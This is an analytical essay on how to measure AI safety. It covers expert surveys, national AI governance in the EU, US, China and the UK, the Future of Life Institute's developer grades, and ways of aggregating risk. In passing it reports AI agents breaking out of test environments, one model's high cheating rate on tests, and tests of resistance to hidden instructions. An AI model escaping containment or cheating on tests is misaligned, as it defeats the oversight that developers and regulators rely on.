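There are good reasons not to rely on these numbers. Only about one in six of the researchers contacted took part in the later rounds, and those who worry about AI may have been more or less likely than others to answer. In 2022 the last two questions went to groups of only 149 and 162 people. The wording also affects the answers more than the year does. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the third probability can't be higher than the second. Yet its median was twice as high, because different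 people answered the two questions and the mention of control may have brought a particular danger to mind.

The more basic objection is that nobody can score such forecasts. A weather forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain every day soon builds up a record. The question of whether a catastrophe will ever happen has no deadline, so it can never resolve as "no", and if the answer is "yes" there may be nobody left to check. A deadline would help only a little. Suppose one expert gives a 5% chance of catastrophe this century, another gives 0.5%, and no catastrophe happens. The first gave that outcome a 95% chance and the second gave it 99.5%, so the result favours the second by a factor of only about 1.05.

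Surveys could ask the same people about smaller and nearer events, such as whether an AI agent will cause more than $100 million in damage within a year. Those answers could be scored, and if a panel kept getting them wrong, its forecasts about extinction would deserve less trust. Right answers would show that the panel understands a kind of failure that has already happened several times, but that understanding may not carry over to a kind that has never happened.

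## Comparing countries

Governments have to act before anyone can score such forecasts, and people often cite what governments do as evidence that AI is becoming safer. That inference has four premises:

1. A law or a public institute exists.
2. It has powers and staff.
3. Officials use them.
4. Developers change what they do as a result.

Most comparisons of countries concentrate on laws and budgets because these are public, while a regulator's dealings with a company often are not. A law's existence shows very little by itself. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024, and in May 2026 its governor signed a replacement that relies on notices. The privacy group EPIC says the new version removes many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A count of states with AI laws would include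 Colorado both before and after the change.

Developers may also change their behaviour without a law, as OpenAI did when it restricted GPT-5.6 to give the US government time to assess it. A comparison of statutes alone would miss such changes.

### A study of 24 countries

The November 2026 report by the World Internet Conference, cited earlier for its incident counts, also assesses how ready 24 countries are to deal with risks from frontier AI. Thirteen of the countries are rich, eight are upper-middle-income, and three (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) are poorer. The assessment covers six dimensions:

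- institutions and organisation
- technical safety and evaluation
- verification and compliance
- monitoring, warning and response
- accountability, including for agents, open models and supply chains
- international coordination and capacity building

These contain 22 indicators, each based on several yes-or-no questions, 130 in all. Researchers answered the questions from public information. They assessed laws and institutions as they stood on 31 August 2026, and counted enforcement and other actions from January 2024 onwards.

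Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge lead the programme behind the study. Ó hÉigeartaigh also chairs the scientific panel that supports enforcement of the EU's AI Act, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The writing group came from institutions in China. The many people who contributed content or comments include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, companies that the rules in question govern.

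Each country gets a tier from S (the highest) to D on each indicator. The rule for incident reporting shows how this works.

| Tier | What the country needs |
|---|---|
| S | An official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, arrangements for passing information on, and a public record of handling a specific incident. It also needs either coverage of near misses or an official response to an incident in a public database |
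| A | A channel, a legal duty and a record of handling an incident |
| B | A channel, a legal duty or arrangements for passing information on; or both a record of handling an incident and an official response to one in a database |
| C | A record of handling an incident, or an official response to one in a database |
| D | None of these |

Suppose a country reaches tier B by opening a web page where people can report AI incidents. It then passes a law that makes reporting compulsory, includes near misses and requires agencies to share what they learn, but it stays in tier B because no agency has handled an incident. When an agency publishes a record of handling its first one, the country jumps to tier S.

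One strength of the rule is that no country can reach the top two tiers on this indicator with documents alone. The study therefore reaches the third premise, which many comparisons do not. But one handled incident counts as much as a hundred, and a country's tier does not depend on whether the developer fixed the problem.

The World Internet Conference describes tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". The table gives the number of countries that have them.

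| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Adversarial testing and evaluation of whole systems | Under 40%, so at most 9 |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | 6 |
| Risk mitigation and control of deployment | 5 |

Countries seem to be much better at writing standards than at controlling what developers release, but part of the gap comes from the scoring rules. A country can reach tier A for standards by adopting an international standard unchanged, joining the committee that writes such standards and publishing a plan for more standards. It can reach tier A for controlling deployment only if its authorities have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A country where no system had needed restricting could not qualify,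 however good its controls were.

France, Germany and Italy also get credit for the same EU regulations, so one law can add three countries to a total. When researchers found no evidence of an arrangement, they recorded "no", which penalises governments that publish little. The World Internet Conference acknowledges that such an arrangement may still exist. It gives no country an overall score and says nobody should read the results as a ranking.

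### A second index with a different purpose

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) gives overall scores to 135 countries. The average is about 35 out of 100. The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa produces the index, with funding from Canadian and British public bodies, among others. Local researchers gathered more than 68,000 data points for it.

The two studies judge governance by different goals. The World Internet Conference assesses whether a country could handle dangerous models and agents. Adams and colleagues start from human rights, so they also look at workers' protection, the environment and the inclusion of marginalised groups. They deduct points for credible evidence that a government uses AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk. A government that tested frontier models thoroughly but used AI to abuse its own citizens could do well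 in the first study and badly in the second.

The studies also cover different periods. Adams and colleagues used data up to 30 September 2025, ten months before the EU could enforce its rules on frontier models, so a country's position in one study can't confirm or contradict its position in the other.

Both nevertheless found that governments write more policy than they carry out. In the global index, about 126 of the 135 governments have made some commitment to responsible AI. Researchers found evidence of implementation for 55% of active frameworks, and for 45% of those in the Global South. This is the best available figure for how often the third premise holds, although it covers all kinds of AI policy, not specifically policy on frontier models. The index does not assess companies' conduct, so it provides no evidence on the fourth premise.

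According to a foreword to the index, the EU AI Act accounts for about two thirds of the enforceable protections gained since the first edition. A rise in the world average can therefore look like many countries acting separately when much of it comes from one law.

### Four jurisdictions in December 2026

The next table applies the four premises to the places where most frontier developers are based or sell their models.

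| | Law or institute | Powers | Known use | Known effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act and AI Office | Can evaluate models, restrict access and impose fines | Two rounds of questions to developers; no penalty | Developers have replied |
| US, federal | No comprehensive law | Mostly persuasion | Requests to delay or limit releases | OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 |
| US, states | Laws in California and New York, among others | Fines and compulsory reports | California's first incident summary is due in 2027 | Hard to separate from earlier voluntary practice |
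| China | Binding rules on AI services | Security assessments before launch | Mostly out of public view | Some companies withdrew features |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, but no frontier AI law | Cannot compel a developer to hand over a model | Tests of more than 30 systems | Developers decide whether to act on the results |

#### The European Union

The EU has the strongest formal powers. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access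 to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

Staffing is a weaker point. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), supported by a panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission has also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*), which could help a small team decide what to investigate.

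The AI Office sent its first formal questions in late August (on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Some of the questions concerned security, testing by outside experts and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks about compliance. Many companies had apparently not met this requirement a year after it began to apply.

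In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's break-ins. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

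KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the companies' answers arrived on 24 November. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites Bloomberg's unnamed sources as saying that formal investigations may open in December or January. The Commission confirms only that it has asked questions and is assessing the replies.

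The break-ins, which alarmed people more than any other failures in 2026, may fall outside the EU's strongest law, the AI Act. They happened during tests, and the Act exempts some research and development before a product reaches the market. But the Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development. If that requirement takes precedence over the exemption, developers will have to treat their test environments as a legal risk, which might improve containment more than another voluntary pledge would.

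The lack of fines after four months is weak evidence either way, because investigations are slow. Draft rules would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Campaigners want faster action. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

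The EU has loosened one part of its AI law and tightened another. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, to 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The same package of amendments banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A single score for "strictness" would have to offset one change against the other, even though they concern different harms.

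#### The United States

Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) that, as of 2 December 2026, US states were still regulating AI and there was no comprehensive federal law. The Trump administration has tried to override state laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed statement by a federal agency, but none of these is a statute. The White House accord is voluntary.

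The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, instead proposed a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

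Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, so her version has a better chance in the Congress that meets in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. For now, it shows what legislators want but has no legal force.

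The states have gone further. California's SB 53 imposes reporting duties, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine up to 3% of turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

The California law has had no clear effect so far. The number of published safety frameworks did not rise between the end of 2025 and September 2026. The five leading American developers already had one, so the law may mainly stop them from withdrawing it. That could become important if competition gets fiercer, but it would not show up in a count of frameworks.

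Counting state AI laws would be misleading because they deal with very different things. The technology trade group CCIA counted 131 state AI bills enacted in 2025. One Illinois law, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate. It may protect job applicants, but it doesn't affect whether a frontier model can break out of a test environment.

#### China

China regulates AI one type of service at a time. It published binding rules on generative AI services in 2023, on labelling AI-generated content in 2025 and on human-like chatbots in April 2026. In May 2026, it published a policy document on AI agents.

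There is some evidence that developers respond to rules. As the rules on human-like chatbots approached, ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable custom human-like agents, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). This is one of the clearer cases of the fourth premise, since the companies were giving up a product feature. But the rules concern users' relationships with chatbots, not the risks of frontier models.

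#### The United Kingdom

The UK has built expertise without legal power. Its AI Security Institute drew on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems for its first trends report, but it still depends on developers for access. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive law and a single regulator.

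The UK institute may find a serious flaw but be unable to delay a release, while the EU's AI Office could restrict a model but may lack the people to find the flaw in time. Giving the UK and the EU a point each for having a public body would treat them as equal.

### The problem of scoring Chinese developers

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek failed on testing and have published no safety framework, but they operate under binding rules that American developers do not face at home. Regulation and publication are different kinds of evidence, so those rules are not a reason to add points to the companies' scores.

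Outsiders can learn something about one company from a test result it publishes, but a national law applies to every company in the country. Points for Chinese law would therefore raise all three developers' scores equally, even if one were far more careful than the others. Laws and published tests also cover different dangers. A Chinese developer could label every image correctly without checking whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. An American developer could publish a thorough test for biological weapons one year and a much weaker one the next without breaking any federal law.

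To put China's compulsory security assessments and published testing on one scale, a scorer would need to decide how much each counts. Nobody outside the process can do this well without knowing what the assessments contain, how often services fail them and what developers then have to change. China's rules also govern services offered to the public in China, so they provide little protection when someone in another country downloads an open-weight Chinese model and runs it without safeguards.

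Scores would be less misleading if they separated "no" from "unknown". Suppose a scorer has ten questions about a Chinese developer. Public documents answer three with "yes" and two with "no", and the other five depend on assessments that only the regulator has seen. If the scorer counts every unknown as "no", the developer gets 30%. If all five answers are actually "yes", it should get 80%. A range of 30% to 80% is less satisfying than a single grade, but it shows that disclosure would resolve more of the uncertainty than further argument about how to weight the questions. It also gives the developer a reason to publish, because only evidence can raise the lower figure.

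### Does strict law produce safe developers?

Being based in a jurisdiction with a strict AI law is evidently not enough to earn a company a good safety grade. Mistral is French, must comply with the AI Act and has signed the EU's code of practice, yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded it last in July 2026. Meta, which has not signed the code, did better than Mistral on testing.

This is weak evidence that the law does not work, because the reviewers published their grades before the Commission could enforce it with fines. Mistral may also have done more than the reviewers could see, because it does not have to publish the framework it must give the AI Office under the code.

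Mistral's location also matters little here, because the AI Act applies to any company that offers models in the EU, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Comparing European developers with American ones therefore cannot show the law's effect. It would be better to follow the same developers from 2025 to 2027 and see whether they adopt practices the Act requires, such as using outside testers, sooner or more thoroughly than other practices critics have asked for. If all their practices improved equally, competition or public pressure could explain the change as well as the law could.

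### International bodies

Models and attacks cross borders easily, so even a country with strong laws depends on what other countries do. Several governments' testing bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They ran a joint test of AI agents in 2025, and in February 2026 the network published points of agreement on how to run automated evaluations. This work makes results from different countries easier to compare, but the network cannot require a developer to submit a model for testing.

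The UN's scientific panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, shortly before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence, and governments decide how to respond. Later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include safe and fair AI development.

The United States and China took a more practical step in September, when the US announced a regular dialogue between the two governments and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). If an agent from one country attacked systems in the other, the channel could help officials establish that nobody had ordered the attack. Its value would depend on the developer telling its own government quickly. Google said nothing about Gemini's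 break-ins for seven weeks, so prompt reporting isn't assured.

In the World Internet Conference's study, 14 of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies and standards work. Only seven had them for sharing warnings across borders and holding joint exercises.

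## Combining the measures into one verdict

The Future of Life Institute combines its 37 indicators into a single grade for each of nine developers, while the World Internet Conference declined to combine its 22 indicators into one score per country. A combined score like the Institute's is called a *composite index*. Nine grades are easier to take in than 333 separate findings (nine developers times 37 indicators). But somebody has to decide which findings count, how much each one counts and which developers to include, and those decisions can change the result as much as anything a developer does.

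### From 37 indicators to a grade

The July 2026 edition is the fourth, and the Future of Life Institute still featured it on its home page in early December. The institute built it in four steps:

1. Staff collected evidence on each developer until 3 June 2026, from public documents, outside tests, the press and a survey of the developers.
2. They sorted the 37 indicators into six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10).
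3. Seven independent reviewers gave each developer a letter grade in the domains they knew about. There were no fixed weights within a domain, so each reviewer decided how much an indicator mattered.
4. The institute turned the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains.

Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it contains. If a reviewer weighs the indicators in a domain equally, each governance indicator counts for 1/24 of the overall score and each information-sharing indicator for 1/60. A company's legal structure then counts two and a half times as much as its record of reporting serious incidents to governments. Probably nobody chose that ratio, which follows from the number of indicators in each domain.

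Two of the information-sharing indicators concern the institute itself. One is whether a developer answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A developer could disagree with that statement and still be careful. But each indicator has a weight of only 1/60, so the two can't change the ranking much.

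### The grades since 2024

| Developer | Late 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) |
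| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |
| Average of all developers graded | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| Average of the six graded every time | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |

The six developers that appear in every edition have improved since 2024, although they declined slightly in the latest one. Most of their gain came between the first two editions.

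Most of Anthropic's apparent improvement in safety is better documentation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) gave Anthropic a C+ for risk assessment, a B- for current harms and a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Those three grades were the same in July 2026. The grades that rose were for safety frameworks (D+ to B-), governance (C+ to B) and information sharing (D+ to B+), and these domains mostly concern what a company writes, promises and discloses. The comparison is rough because the institute has changed some indicators and renamed the last domain.

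An average can also rise while one of its parts gets much worse. Between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and the December edition, OpenAI's grade for current harms fell from B to C-, yet its overall score rose from 2.10 to 2.31 because better grades in other domains outweighed the drop. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, attributes the general drop in the current harms domain largely to incidents involving ChatGPT, though the institute had also replaced some of the tests in that domain. Anyone who thinks that good disclosure shouldn't compensate for harm could instead grade each developer by its worst domain. In July 2026 that would have given Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F.

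### Did safety change between December and July?

Of the eight developers that already had a letter grade, one rose (Meta), four fell (OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek) and three stayed the same (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud). But seven of the eight numerical scores fell. The counts differ because the letter grades are rounded. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI lost its plus when its score fell by 0.03, while Alibaba Cloud kept its D- even though its score fell by 0.11.

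A change as small as OpenAI's could come from a change in the panel alone. Two of the eight reviewers who graded in the Future of Life Institute's December edition did not take part in July, and one new reviewer joined. Suppose three reviewers give a developer 2.0 in a domain and a fourth gives it 1.0, for a domain score of 1.75. If the fourth reviewer leaves, the domain score becomes 2.0 and the overall score rises by 0.04, which is more than OpenAI lost.

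The institute also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, to the current harms domain. These probably did not cause the general fall, because four of the eight developers got a better letter grade in that domain than before.

The survey is a more promising explanation. Meta answered it for July but not for December, and its score rose by 0.22. xAI did the reverse and lost 0.52. A company that stops answering gives reviewers less to credit, even if nothing changes inside it. But the others don't fit this pattern. Z.ai answered both times and lost 0.24, and DeepSeek answered neither time and lost 0.55, the biggest drop.

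DeepSeek's drop may have more to do with how the reviewers treated Chinese law. In December they commended several practices that Chinese regulation requires. In July the Future of Life Institute wrote that the ratings of the three Chinese developers largely reflected their regulatory environment rather than safety leadership. All three got an F for risk assessment, down from a D or D+. If the reviewers had decided to give less credit for obeying the law, the result would have been roughly the same even with no change at the companies.

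The results for Meta and xAI are the most clearly linked to behaviour, since Meta published a more detailed safety framework and xAI had weakened many of its commitments. But the change in who answered the survey would have moved their results in the same direction, so nobody can say how much of the movement reflects a real change in behaviour.

It's also unclear what the reviewers are grading. The institute asks them to apply absolute standards rather than rank developers against one another. But a reviewer who asks whether a practice is adequate will give the same practice a lower grade once models become more dangerous. Stuart Russell, one of the seven, complained to the Future of Life Institute that companies had backed away from releasing systems only with safety measures that match their capability. If others on the panel think the same way, a falling grade is evidence of a shrinking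 safety margin, and a developer's grade could fall even if its practices hadn't worsened.

### Mistral's objection and the institute's own caveats

Mistral came last the first time it appeared in a ranking of AI risk management. According to Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, the company replied that the method suits closed models and penalises open-weight ones, since businesses that download open-weight models can add their own controls.

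This is partly true. One indicator, for example, measures how well a developer prevents people from removing safeguards by retraining the model, and no developer can prevent that once the model is on somebody else's computer. But most of the 37 indicators have nothing to do with openness. An open-weight developer can publish a safety framework, test for dangerous capabilities before release, protect whistleblowers and answer a survey. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release many open-weight models, and all three scored higher. Openness even seems to go with better disclosure. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* of 2025, the five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones in every domain.

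Mistral also told AFP (via Boursorama) that it complies with the AI Act. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said his staff had contacted the company many times but it had not answered the questionnaire. NDTV quotes him as "very disappointed" with the result, given Europe's leadership on AI safety.

Mistral's argument is stronger for responsible customers, such as banks, than for criminals. An index of developers misses any filters that a bank adds to a model it runs, but criminals will not add controls to prevent their own misuse.

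The Future of Life Institute admits several weaknesses in its assessment that Mistral did not mention. It can't assess how well developers protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. It also says its focus on documents may undervalue a company's safety culture. In the current harms domain, it relies heavily on benchmarks, which it regards as a minimum, and one reviewer called the result "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". That domain barely covers dependence on chatbots, damage to education and concentration of power. Because the institute stopped collecting information on 3 June, no developer's grade reflects the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

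### Who is in the average

The nine scores in the July edition average 1.27. Without Mistral, the other eight average 1.39. The institute wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, and Mistral is the only European one. Including it for geographic coverage lowered the average by 0.12 without any company becoming less safe. This is a *composition effect*, a change in an average caused by a change in its members.

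The average published score fell by 0.28 from December to July. Lower scores for the eight developers account for 0.16 of the drop, and the addition of Mistral accounts for the rest.

The next edition could have the opposite problem. DeepSeek had no model among the top ten when the institute chose its companies, and the institute kept it for only one more edition. If DeepSeek leaves and every other score stays the same, the average will rise to 1.38. A newspaper could then report that AI developers had become safer, when the only change was that one of the worst-graded companies had left the list.

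Following a fixed group avoids this, as the last row of the table of grades does for six developers. Their score in July 2026 was well above its 2024 level, while the average of all developers was almost back where it started. But a fixed group goes out of date. The six developers of 2024 do not include DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, and none of the four editions includes a grade for Xiaomi. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, published by Tom's Hardware in October 2026, compared several open-weight models, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored highest among them.

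### Does the ranking depend on the weights?

Giving the six domains equal weight is a choice, as any other weighting would be. The next table shows the July scores recalculated from the published letter grades for each domain. In the last two columns, one domain gets half the weight and the other five get a tenth each.

| Developer | Published score | Equal weights, from letters | Half on current harms | Half on risk assessment |
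|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.61 | 2.45 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.06 | 2.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.97 | 2.09 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 1.09 | 0.41 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The recalculated scores are lower because the letter grades round down. An F can stand for any score from 0 to just under 0.7. This rounding alone is enough to put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, so the 0.01 gap between them is not meaningful.

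The top and bottom of the ranking barely depend on the weights. Google DeepMind has a higher letter grade than each of the six developers below it in all six domains, so no set of weights can move any of them into the top three. In every domain, Anthropic's grade is at least as high as OpenAI's, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's. All three have a C+ on risk assessment, but the institute says OpenAI leads there, so a reader who cared only about that domain would put OpenAI first. Mistral, at the bottom, does not have a higher grade than any other developer in any domain.

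The middle of the ranking, however, changes with the weights. With half the weight on current harms, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai overtake Meta, and DeepSeek overtakes xAI. With half the weight on risk assessment, xAI moves up to fifth. Whether Meta is safer than Alibaba Cloud therefore depends on how the reader defines safety, and scores given to two decimal places make this hard to see.

A grade for a whole company also combines models that behave very differently, so it can fail to describe any of them accurately. In Gray Swan's tests, one Google model was the best at resisting hidden instructions, and another had the highest cheating rate that iAfrica reports.

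### Three ways to measure the world

Judging AI safety worldwide requires combining developers' scores as well as indicators. Three methods seem reasonable: a simple average, an average weighted by how much people use each developer's models, or the score of the least safe developer whose models can cause serious harm. In the following invented example, every developer's models can cause serious harm, and each score is out of 100.

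| | Score, year 1 | Share of use, year 1 | Score, year 2 | Share of use, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 80 | 60% | 90 | 40% |
| Developer B | 50 | 30% | 55 | 20% |
| Developer C | 20 | 10% | 20 | 40% |
| Simple average | 50 | | 55 | |
| Average weighted by use | 65 | | 55 | |
| Least safe capable developer | 20 | | 20 | |

Safety improved, got worse or stayed the same, depending on the method. People moved to developer C, perhaps because it was cheaper, and this lowered the usage-weighted average by 10 points even though no developer's own score fell.

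The right way to combine the measures depends on how the harm comes about. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the American economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low, round island divided into slices like a cake, where each owner builds a dike along their own piece of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest dike, however high the others are, so flood protection there is a *weakest-link* good. With most shared goods, such as clean air, everybody's contribution adds to a total, and an average is that total divided by the number of contributors. With a *best-shot* good, only the largest contribution matters. If one laboratory finds a cure, the others' failures don't reduce its value.

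| Type | What determines the result | AI examples |
|---|---|---|
| Total or average | Every developer, in proportion to use | False medical answers, biased hiring decisions, leaks of private data |
| Weakest link | The least safe developer with a capable model | Misuse by attackers who can choose their model |
| Best shot | The most successful developer | Finding software flaws so that others can fix them, inventing a better way to monitor agents |

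For everyday mistakes such as bad medical advice, the average weighted by use is the right one, because a model's mistakes affect more people when more people use it. A simple average would count a chatbot with a thousand users as heavily as one with a billion.

Deliberate misuse is close to a pure weakest-link problem, because attackers can choose the model that is easiest to break. Money for safeguards would therefore achieve most at the developer whose safeguards are weakest. A leading company could help, for instance, by giving away its filters.

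The risk that a model escapes control lies somewhere in between. In the earlier example of three developers, the least careful one contributed most of the total risk, but the others added to it. Each additional careless developer creates another chance for a model to escape, whereas a second low dike on Hirshleifer's island does no further damage once the sea has flooded in.

A weak model can't help with every kind of harm, so the minimum has to be worked out separately for each danger. The list of developers to include grows as weaker models catch up.

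### How long a safeguard at a few developers lasts

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the same lag applies to a dangerous skill, safeguards that only the leading developers use will keep that skill from becoming widely available for about four months. After that, anyone can download a model with the same skill and remove its safeguards.

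A four-month delay before open-weight models catch up can still help a lot. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could repair thousands of flaws it had found in software. Suppose there are 6,000 such flaws and engineers fix 1,000 a month. If an equally capable open-weight model appears four months later, attackers could use the 2,000 flaws that remain, but without the delay they could have used all 6,000. If the engineers fixed 1,500 a month, they would finish just as the open-weight model appeared.

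Careful research may take longer than this. The biology trial with beginners was published almost six months after its last laboratory session. If a trial like it found that a new closed model was dangerous, an open-weight model of similar ability might already be available to download when the results came out.

The estimate describes ability in general, and the lag for any one skill could be longer or shorter. In cybersecurity there are signs that it is already short. Tom's Hardware reports results on CyberGym-E2E-AA, an end-to-end cybersecurity test:

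| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 Preview | 82% |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro (open-weight) | 79% |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | 78% |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash (open-weight) | 74% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 74% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

The two models at the bottom are certainly not the least skilled. Both declined some tasks, and on a related test Astra scored 63%, the same as Xiaomi's model. Their scores near zero are probably a sign of safeguards at work. But those safeguards do little to limit what an attacker can do if a free download completes 79% of the same tasks. (Mistral had promised to publish Large 4's weights by the end of October.)

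The divide in this table isn't simply between open and closed models. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Luna are closed, and Luna comes from the same company as Astra. For a weakest-link risk, the individual model may be the unit to watch, since even a careful developer can have one with weak safeguards in its range. The refusals also have a downside, because people who defend computer networks need many of the same skills as attackers.

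### When restraint moves use elsewhere

If one developer restricts a model, some of its users will go to another. This is called *displacement*, and it can cancel the benefit of restraint or even reverse it. Suppose that a developer withdraws a service whose uses cause harm with probability *r*, that a share *d* of those uses moves to a rival, and that each causes harm there with probability *R*. The restriction reduces the number of harmful events only if

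*d* × *R* < *r*, or *d* < *r*/*R*

For example, suppose a developer restricts 1,000 uses that each have a 1% chance of causing harm, and the chance is 4% at a rival. The restriction prevents 10 harmful events at the first developer. If 10% of the uses move to the rival, they cause 4 harmful events there, for a net reduction of 6. If 40% move, they cause 16, for a net increase of 6. The break-even point is 25%. A wider safety gap between the two developers lowers that point, so displacement is most concerning for the safest developers.

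Rivals are willing to take the customers. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral is pitching the model to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. These businesses have reason to worry, because on 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Mythos, and Anthropic took the model offline until the government lifted the ban on 30 June. Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has also said his company will not slow down and called the American safety debate a cover for his rivals' negligence.

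Military work offers a similar example. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI is committed to deploying AI in the military "without ideological constraints". This does not show that xAI took over the same work, but a buyer who dislikes one developer's limits evidently has alternatives.

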